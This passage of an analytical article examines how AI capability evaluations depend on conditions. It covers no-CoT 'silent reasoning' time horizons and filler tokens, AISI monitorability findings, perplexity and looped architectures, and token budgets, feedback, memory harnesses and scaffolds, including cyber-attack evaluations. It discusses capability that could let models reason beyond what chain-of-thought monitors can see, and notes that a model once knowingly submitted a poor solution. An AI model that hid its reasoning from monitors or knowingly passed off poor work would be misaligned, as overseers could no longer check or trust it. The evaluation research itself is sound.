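The second model is more reliable than the first on short problems and less reliable on long ones. Its 80% horizon is two minutes, compared with one minute for the first model. METR (2026) gives the general formula for the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/b), in a post on its modelling assumptions.

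Real results never fall exactly on a curve, so researchers look for the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Suppose a model solves a two-minute problem and fails an eight-minute one, and b is fixed at 1 for simplicity. If h is four minutes, each of these outcomes has a probability of 2/3, so the probability of both is 0.44. If h is one minute or 16 minutes, the probability of both is only 0.30. Four minutes is therefore the better estimate, and testing hundreds of problems makes the estimate much more precise.

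The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends of the data separately, as METR (2026) pointed out in January. METR's later post gives an example from its own test suite. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and these failures made the fitted curve shallow. When METR's analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A horizon from a no-CoT test has the same weakness if a model sometimes makes formatting mistakes on trivial problems.

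The method also relies on accurate human times. If every time were twice as long as it should be, the horizon would be twice as long too, but its growth rate from one model to the next would be the same. Random errors tend to exaggerate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks listed as longest in a set are likely to be ones whose times were overestimated. METR calculates that when its researchers estimated a task's length without timing anyone, about 80% of their estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length.

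### Three and a half minutes

In a post of 26 December 2025, Greenblatt applied METR's method to mathematics problems that models answered without chain-of-thought reasoning. His 907 problems included roughly 600 from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and about 250 from Hungarian high-school competitions. About 40 came from a recent Harvard–MIT tournament, which took place after the models' training data ended. Many of the problems need little more than basic algebra.

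He had no human times for these problems, so he asked Opus 4.5 to estimate, with written reasoning, how long the median AIME participant would take to solve each one. By these estimates, Opus 4.5 had a no-CoT 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months.

The 3.5-minute figure doesn't depend much on the shape of the curve, because Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems in the three-to-four-minute range, where there was plenty of data. It did so when each prompt stated the problem five times, which suggests that the figure includes the benefit of repetition. Mistakes in the answer key don't explain most of the failures either. Greenblatt thought that perhaps 2% or more of the recorded answers were wrong, but the same model solved 97.6% of the easier problems with written reasoning.

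The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. Greenblatt thought they seemed "roughly reasonable" but said timing actual people would be better. He considered the estimates not very meaningful below half a minute, which makes horizons for the weakest models hard to measure. Having Opus 4.5 rate the problems and then take the test is also somewhat circular. If it gave longer times to problems it found hard, the scale would partly measure difficulty for Opus 4.5 instead of for students. Success would then fall more consistently as "human time" increased than it would on a scale based on real people.

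The 3.5-minute horizon refers to the time a person needs, not the time the model spends reasoning. The model produces a short answer in a few forward passes, which takes a small fraction of a second per token. The AIME participant can use scratch paper while the model may not write out its reasoning, so it would be a mistake to read the horizon as the model's equivalent of mental arithmetic.

### Does meaningless text help a model think?

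Greenblatt's separate experiments with filler tokens show how much a no-CoT score can depend on apparently trivial details. Adding a count from 1 to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, or about 50 more problems solved. If filler had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 2.5 million experiments. A row of dots gave 50%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum (placeholder Latin) gave 51%. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

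The gains rose fairly smoothly with the amount of added text, although very large amounts of filler often hurt performance. Repetition helped models as far back as Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. Models that could use repetition well gained about 0.4 doublings of their time horizon, a factor of about 1.3. Without repetition, a 3.5-minute horizon would be roughly 2.7 minutes.

The extra text may help because it lets the network do more computation before it answers. The network processes every token in the prompt, including the meaningless ones, and can use the results when it produces the answer. To find (37 × 24) + (58 × 13), for example, it might calculate the two products at different places in the filler and then add them. Filler helps much less with a long chain of steps that each depend on the last, because it adds almost nothing to the number of operations the network can do in sequence.

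A commenter on the post suggested a simpler explanation. Greenblatt had told the model in the prompt that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". This wording might have improved performance by hinting that the question called for a careful, correct answer, since small changes of wording often affect how models perform. The commenter proposed describing the filler as a distraction that gave the model space to forget the problem. Greenblatt tried different framings with Opus 4.5 and found that adding the filler affected performance, but changing its description made almost no difference.

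This is good evidence that the explanation in the prompt didn't cause the gain. The filler could still work as a cue, since three hundred irrelevant numbers might themselves mark a question as unusual. But a cue would probably produce a sudden jump, so the smooth rise in performance with more filler fits extra computation better. A sharper test would compare problems that split into independent parts with equally hard ones whose steps must follow in order. Extra computation should help more with the first kind, whereas a cue should help equally with both.

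The benefit might also be limited to arithmetic, which features heavily in Greenblatt's problems. He found gains on word problems too, but a model could improve on those by doing the sums better. Repetition also helped in other experiments that required chaining facts together, such as naming the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death (76, osmium). This makes it less likely that the benefit comes only from better arithmetic, at least for repetition.

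Whatever the mechanism, a tester who states each question once in the prompt will get a lower score than one who states it five times, even though neither allows written reasoning. Two no-CoT horizons are comparable only if their prompts repeat the question a similar number of times.

### Forty minutes

On 2 December 2026, almost a year after Greenblatt's post, AISI published its own results from pre-release tests of frontier models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take strong mathematics competition students about 40 minutes. For models that AISI had tested earlier, the figure was at most about six minutes.

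Forty minutes is a long time for a competition problem. The AIME gives students three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each.

Both sets of human times are estimates for strong competition students, and Greenblatt's refer specifically to the median AIME participant. But 凤凰网 does not report how AISI estimated its times, which problems it used, whether it repeated them in the prompt, or what success rate the figures are based on, though 50% is the natural reading. Most of Greenblatt's problems would take a person between one and ten minutes, which is too short to measure a 40-minute horizon well, so AISI presumably used harder ones. Without a common set of problems and human times, it is not safe to conclude that silent reasoning has improved by a factor of 40/3.5, or about 11, since Opus 4.5.

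If horizons had kept doubling every nine months from 3.5 minutes, the best model would have reached about nine minutes after a year, and 40 minutes only in mid-2028. For Astra to fit that trend, AISI's times would have to be about four and a half times as long as Greenblatt's for the same problems. Estimates of task length can be that far off for a single task, but only a consistent error in one direction would shift the whole scale that much. AISI's figure for earlier models is also evidence against an error that large, because correcting for it would reduce their best result from six minutes to less than a minute and a half on Greenblatt's scale, well below what he measured for Opus 4.5.

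The comparison within AISI's results is safer, since an error that scales all the time estimates by the same factor cancels out. A rise from six minutes to 40 is a factor of 6.7, or about 2.7 doublings. The estimates could still be less accurate for long problems than for short ones. If the 40-minute problems really took students 20 minutes and the six-minute ones took six, the improvement would be a factor of 3.3. That would still be large, and it would matter for any safety argument that assumes a model must write out its reasoning to do something difficult.

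### What makes a model better at silent reasoning?

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and fourteen colleagues found that no-CoT reasoning improves when the base model has lower perplexity, and that some changes in architecture also improve it. A base model is a network that has been pretrained to predict a huge body of text but not yet trained further to follow instructions or reason at length.

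Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, in which the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is the exponential of this number. Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so on average it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

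Better prediction plausibly goes with better silent reasoning, because in pretraining the network has to predict each token without writing anything first, and ordinary text often gives results without their working. For example, a receipt may list three prices and then the total. To predict the total reliably, the network has to add the prices internally, so the receipt is in effect a small no-CoT test. Much of the later training of reasoning models instead rewards good answers reached after a long chain of thought, which doesn't necessarily improve what the models can do without one.

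OpenAI's perplexity figures fit the timing of AISI's result. Pachocki (2026) published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

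If perplexity drives no-CoT ability, that ability should have improved slowly in OpenAI's models for several years and then quickly in 2026, with a jump at GPT-6 Astra. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and no-CoT ability are strongly correlated, and asks every frontier developer to publish both measures for its models. But a correlation across successive models is weaker evidence of causation than it may seem, because newer models usually also differ from older ones in size, data and design.

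Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz notes that it depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, dividing by the number of tokens gives the first model a log-perplexity of 2 and the second 2.5. Testing both models on the same problems is a better way to compare their silent reasoning.

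Architecture could matter at least as much in Astra's case. draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its intermediate results through the same layers several times before producing each token. Sixty layers used four times would allow as many sequential steps as 240 layers used once. Looping would therefore raise the network's opaque serial depth, so it could do longer calculations between one token and the next.

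The published results do not separate these two causes for Astra, which came after a sharp fall in perplexity and may also have a new design. To separate them, a developer could train a looped network and an ordinary one to the same perplexity and give both the same no-CoT problems. If the looped network had the longer horizon, perplexity alone would understate what such models can do without writing out their reasoning.

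## How much do longer reasoning, tools and a better scaffold add?

Testers who let a model reason in writing before it answers have to decide how much it may write and whether it also gets tools, memory, feedback and further attempts. Written reasoning alone can double a score, as it did when Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 up to 12,000 tokens for each mathematics problem. A long cyber or software task can take hundreds or thousands of times as many tokens, and the other features then matter too. A scaffold usually combines them, so testers who compare two scaffolds may find a large difference without learning which feature caused it.

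McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) separated some of these effects for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and reused AISI's results from two cyber evaluations, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

Three of the five main benchmarks give the model tools: TerminalBench 2.0 (86 command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Pro (100 changes to real software) and FrontierMath (12 problems from the public set). The two without tools are Humanity's Last Exam (100 short-answer questions for experts) and HealthBench Hard (100 medical conversations, which a grader scores against doctors' checklists). In the cyber evaluations, ten models tried 71 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a small system to find hidden text. Five models tried The Last Ones, a 32-step attack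 on a simulated company network.

All the models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, ReAct, in which a model takes an action, sees the result and then takes another. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, or 50 or 100 million in the cyber evaluations. No model in the study could take in that much text at once, so whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary by the model, a technique called compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if the model kept giving the same one.

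Each model had ten runs at each task. In five of them, the scaffold replied to every answer with the same message, which didn't indicate whether the answer was right. In the other five, it reported whether each answer was correct (or how many points it had earned, on HealthBench) and ended the run after the first fully correct answer. The cyber evaluations used only this second condition.

### More tokens

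To show how success depends on the budget, the team drew a cumulative success curve. For run i, let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model has used when it first submits a correct answer. Then

Sᵢ(t) = 1 if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and Sᵢ(t) stays at 0 if the model never succeeds. The curve for N runs is their average:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

On HealthBench, the best score in the run replaces the 1. Suppose a model makes five runs at a task and succeeds in three, after 0.5, 2 and 8 million tokens. The curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million.

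This curve is much like the speed-accuracy curve for people, with tokens in place of seconds, except that it can never fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one. It assumes that the model would have worked the same way on a smaller budget, which may be false if the scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left.

The team then measured how fast the curve was still rising at the largest budget tested, or cap:

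g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percent, and g is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60% to 61.5% over the last doubling of the budget, g is 1.5/0.301, or about 5. The team treated any g below 1 as a plateau.

The average gains from the budgets that evaluators typically use to the much larger ones in this study were as follows.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points |
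|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains are very uncertain. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average model solved between one and two more. Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models, stopped improving early on FrontierMath, while later models mostly kept improving. The result for Humanity's Last Exam rests on more questions, but the gain was 15.5 points when the scaffold told models whether they were right and only 8.3 when it didn't.

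The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use large token budgets there. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers found that success on these two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so a budget of 1 million would have considerably understated the models' abilities. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. Extra tokens may do little for a model that lacks the medical knowledge, though McFadyen and colleagues suspect that the scaffold and the grader also contributed to the flat scores.

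On the capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. This result can reflect a very small gain, because g is above 1 if just two of the 355 runs (five at each of 71 challenges) first succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens. Some of the newest models also have little room left to improve. AISI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens.

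According to The Decoder, models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. This share is small but important for safety, because a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who capped the budget at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could finish it.

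AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models performed on this attack and on a shorter one against an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues used, however, two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps.

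### What newer models do with a large budget

A newer model might score higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or fails less often. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for those tasks, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them.

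They then estimated how each measure changed with a model's release date, allowing for task difficulty. On the capture-the-flag challenges, reach grew by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, and reliability grew by about 22. The newest model also needed about a quarter as many tokens per solved challenge as the oldest, or about 40% as many on the 27 challenges that every model could solve.

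The token savings were less consistent on other benchmarks. Newer models improved in reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and in reliability on all but HealthBench, but on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam they used about as many tokens per solved task as older models. An old budget can still limit newer models even as they get more efficient, because they also take on harder tasks. On the cyber challenges, they gained more than older models from each tenfold increase in tokens. Keeping the budget small can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

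### More attempts, with and without feedback

Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The gain over the first answer alone was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 points, and smallest on FrontierMath, at 6.4. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench each gained about 14 points, and TerminalBench gained about 10.

These figures come from lenient scoring, which counts a run as a success if any answer in it was right. In a run without feedback, a model can submit the right answer, replace it with a wrong one and still get credit. When the team scored each of these runs on a single answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

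The effect of feedback is clearest on Humanity's Last Exam. Models got about a quarter of the questions right on their first answer. Further answers raised this by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points with it, to about half. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 points with it. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

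Telling a model whether its answer is right can inflate its score by letting it guess and check. A model that has narrowed a question down to eight equally likely answers has a 12.5% chance of success with one attempt, but is certain to succeed with eight attempts and feedback after each. The team removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. Feedback also keeps a model working. Without it, 98% of the runs on that benchmark ended because the model kept repeating an answer, often a wrong one.

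Whether a tester should give the model feedback depends on what a real user could check. An attacker who tries an exploit can see whether it worked, so feedback is realistic in many cyber tests. On a real network, though, each failed attempt may alert the defenders. Someone who follows a model's advice in a laboratory may wait weeks to learn whether it was right, so a test that corrects the model immediately would overstate how much the model helps that person.

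The team also compared using a token budget for one long run with splitting it equally among ten shorter runs, counting a success if at least one run found the answer. At the full budget, splitting raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On the three benchmarks with tools, it added only 3 to 6 points, and it helped only near the top of the range of budgets tested. A short run at a software task may end before the model has made much progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with a single long run.

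Much of the HealthBench gain may come from errors by the grader, GPT-4o-mini, a small and rather unreliable model. Compared with the agreed scores of two stronger models, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a benchmark where a score of 0.38 counted as success. The best of ten scores is likely to be one that the grader set too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of an average but not of a maximum. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the best of ten equally good answers would score about 0.37 too high on average. The actual errors clustered on particular questions, which weakens the effect, but grading errors could still explain a good part of the gain. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much more trustworthy, because the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

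Readers often can't tell how much of this applies to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for these benchmarks and found that 42 omitted the token budget and 28 omitted the number of answers a model could submit.

### Memory

Every run in the main AISI experiment used compaction, so its results can't show what happens when a model loses access to its earlier work. ARC-AGI-3, a test on puzzle games, comes closer to showing this. Players get no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people take.

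In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model has to rely on the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

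| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
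| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

In the standard harness, more reasoning helped a great deal, at least from low effort upwards. In the adapter it made almost no difference, but the scores were so close to 100% that any benefit would have been hard to see. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance could explain why Astra did better with no effort than with low effort. The gap between the harnesses is far too large and consistent to be chance.

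On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, so the adapter's advantage did not come from using more tokens. Astra probably used fewer because it could remember how a game worked instead of working it out again before every move.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. This was not a no-CoT test, since Astra could still write notes and had many turns in which to learn. But the result is puzzling if preserved reasoning explains the adapter's advantage, because with the effort set to none there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points. Compaction may account for most of that gain. ARC Prize switched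 on preserved reasoning and compaction together, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI had run a similar experiment on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By its account, the original harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. It does not give the gain from each setting separately. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's test of Astra supports OpenAI's diagnosis.

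Much of the progress on this benchmark came from better models. The Next Web warns that the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, 55 points above Sol's, and the adapter added another 37 points. A few months earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

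### Commercial coding scaffolds

A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. METR mostly measures time horizons with two general scaffolds of its own. Critics have suggested it would get better results with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. In February 2026, METR compared these products with its own scaffolds on its current task suite.

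METR's simpler scaffold is a ReAct loop. In its other scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the best-rated one. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor. Claude Code can also start extra copies of the model to search files or plan. Both commercial products have much longer instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list.

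METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about the same as a coin toss. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's scaffold, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

Token limits don't seem to explain the result. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task, and its horizon barely changed when METR raised this to 32 million with Claude Code. The transcripts suggest other reasons. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once realised at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People normally use both products interactively and can correct such mistakes, but in METR's tests the model works alone.

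This is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 result, because in a ReAct loop the model can already see what happened after its earlier actions, so Claude Code had no comparable handicap to remove. METR's comparison doesn't show that all scaffolds are equally good, since METR compared each product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model. Early measurements had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Time horizons also have wide margins of error, so METR could have missed a moderate difference. METR thinks better instructions for working alone might improve the commercial scaffolds somewhat.

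### Planning and tools

A comparison on general office-style tasks found larger differences. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) gave five models 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out with them.

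The largest gap was for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault, which mainly affected Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Counting them as wrong penalizes the scaffold for an unrelated bug, but excluding them may remove harder questions, since the fault arose when a model tried to fetch web pages. A further check, on questions that every model had completed at least once in every scaffold, gave results close to the lower figure.

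The scaffolds also had different tools, so planning alone doesn't explain the gap. The ReAct loop had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. On the harder questions, models averaged 22 tool calls with ReAct and about nine and six with the other two. This could be because they worked more efficiently with a plan, or because a search takes fewer calls than clicking through a website. Models wrote about a third less with the planning scaffolds, so extra tokens can't explain those scaffolds' advantage.

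Only the two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them best isolates the effect of how the work is arranged. On the harder questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% when it wrote the whole plan first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. On the easier questions, Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 23% with a complete plan, well below its results in both other scaffolds. Arranging the work differently can therefore change a score by ten points or more even with the same model and tools, but the better arrangement depends on the model.

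Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the faulty attempts excluded, this held among Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus was the most sensitive of the three. An easy test can therefore make it seem that the choice of scaffold no longer matters for a strong model.

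All of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, to save money. The planning scaffolds might well have a smaller advantage with it on, because writing a plan gets the model to do some of the thinking it would otherwise do in its reasoning mode.

### When a scaffold changes the question

A scaffold can also lower a score by passing on the task incorrectly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with and without scaffolds on questions about bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unnecessary refusals. These questions measure how well models behave rather than what they can do, but the same fault could affect a test of dangerous capabilities.

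In 60,112 scored answers, a ReAct scaffold and a scaffold with a critic each lowered the overall rate of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter. The ReAct result is weak evidence about the effect of tools, because the models used a tool in only about a quarter of those runs. A third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model, and has a final copy combine the results. It lowered the rate by 7.3 points.

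Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the copies that worked on the parts almost never received the answer options. In a sample of worker prompts, Gringras found options in at most five prompts at any position. Those copies were in effect answering an open-ended question, and the final copy had to match their work to the options. The score on the truthfulness test fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

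Gringras separately tested the effect of format by asking the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, models scored 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and another AI model marked the open-ended ones, so these differences include the effect of the different marking methods.

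The scaffold's effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Across the whole study, the choice of scaffold explained just 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Opposite effects like these cancel out in that figure, so it doesn't reliably predict how a scaffold will affect any one model. A tester who sees a score drop in a new scaffold can start by checking that the prompts each copy of the model received still contain the whole task.

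## Do the three conditions measure the same ability?

Changing the test condition may change which ability a task tests, even when every copy of a model receives the whole task. A time limit can do this in a human exam, which raises the question of how far research on exams applies to models. The obvious comparison matches tokens to seconds, turns to steps, and tools to aids such as calculators.

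Tokens do behave somewhat like seconds. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, took van der Linden's model of speed and ability and put the length of the chain of thought where he had response time:

E(ln T) = ω − φτ

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, ω is how much reasoning the item demands, τ is the model's speed, and φ is how strongly speed affects length on that item. They fitted this equation, along with one for correct answers, to data from more than 80 open models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Taking length into account cut the average error in predicting which problems a model would solve from 0.27 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. More capable models consistently had lower speeds, meaning that they wrote more.

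Because of this link, the method treats a long chain of thought as a sign of ability. On the 2025 AIME, it ranked a Qwen model that solved 14 problems above a related model that solved 15, because the first wrote about 750 more tokens per problem. Using length this way may help predict scores, but a safety test shouldn't rate a model as more dangerous because it writes more.

The same items sometimes slow down both people and models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found this for problems that ask for the most likely explanation, even after controlling for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence between people and models in a task with made-up words. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out that even a strong correlation would not mean that models reason as people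 do.

Turns are a looser match for steps. A scaffold can count and cap turns, unlike the steps in a person's head, but a turn may contain anything from a single command to a whole program. Tools match calculators fairly well, since both do part of the work and help more with some questions than others.

### Cut off, or told to be brief

Students with limited exam time usually skip questions that look hopeless and prioritize those worth the most marks. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with one token budget for the whole exam and a stated number of points for each problem. The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given. The points had almost no effect on how many tokens they used on each problem (the correlations were between 0 and .11), and later problems got less attention, especially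 in long exams. On the 20-problem exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash used no tokens on 69% of the problems.

When an exam gives a model one budget for all its problems, a low score partly reflects how badly the model divided that budget. A tester who wants to know which problems the model can solve should therefore give each problem its own budget. In a long cyber attack, though, deciding which lead to pursue is part of the task.

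Models also respond weakly to an announced limit, as Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) found in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* They first tested unannounced limits. They stopped Qwen3-14B after a set number of tokens, closed its reasoning, and took the multiple-choice option to which it then gave the highest probability. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048, 76.6% after 8,192, and 76.8% when the model was left to finish. The curve rises and flattens much like the ones Lohman drew for people. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points when they swapped in reasoning of the same length from another question, so the content of the reasoning matters too.

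They then announced a limit in the prompt and asked for concise reasoning. When they raised the announced limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens on graduate-level science questions, the median reasoning length rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. The prompt did make the reasoning 12–17% shorter than usual, but made little difference to accuracy at a given cut-off. Gonthier's students, by contrast, sped up from the first problem when they had a time limit they didn't need.

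An instruction to reason concisely and give a usable answer early, with no number, worked better. It raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 3.8 points at 512 tokens. Some of the gain came from runs that finished sooner, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs of runs that were both still unfinished, so the instruction had changed the reasoning as well as its length. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

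OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have a trained effort setting instead of such instructions. Carlon and colleagues let a low- or medium-effort run finish, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length. The finished runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the cut-off ones. In a separate comparison at 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort advantage came from questions where only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither had finished, the differences were small and mixed. High-effort runs could be more accurate if they had time to finish.

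Two testers can allow the same number of tokens and measure different things. A student stopped without warning after one minute has half of a two-minute solution, but a student who knows the limit beforehand may look for a shorter method. Similarly, a surprise cap measures how far a model has got through a long piece of reasoning, while a low effort setting measures how well it does with a short one. The experiments used mostly multiple-choice questions, where half-finished reasoning can still point to an option, whereas an unfinished exploit is usually much less useful.

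### What silent reasoning leaves out

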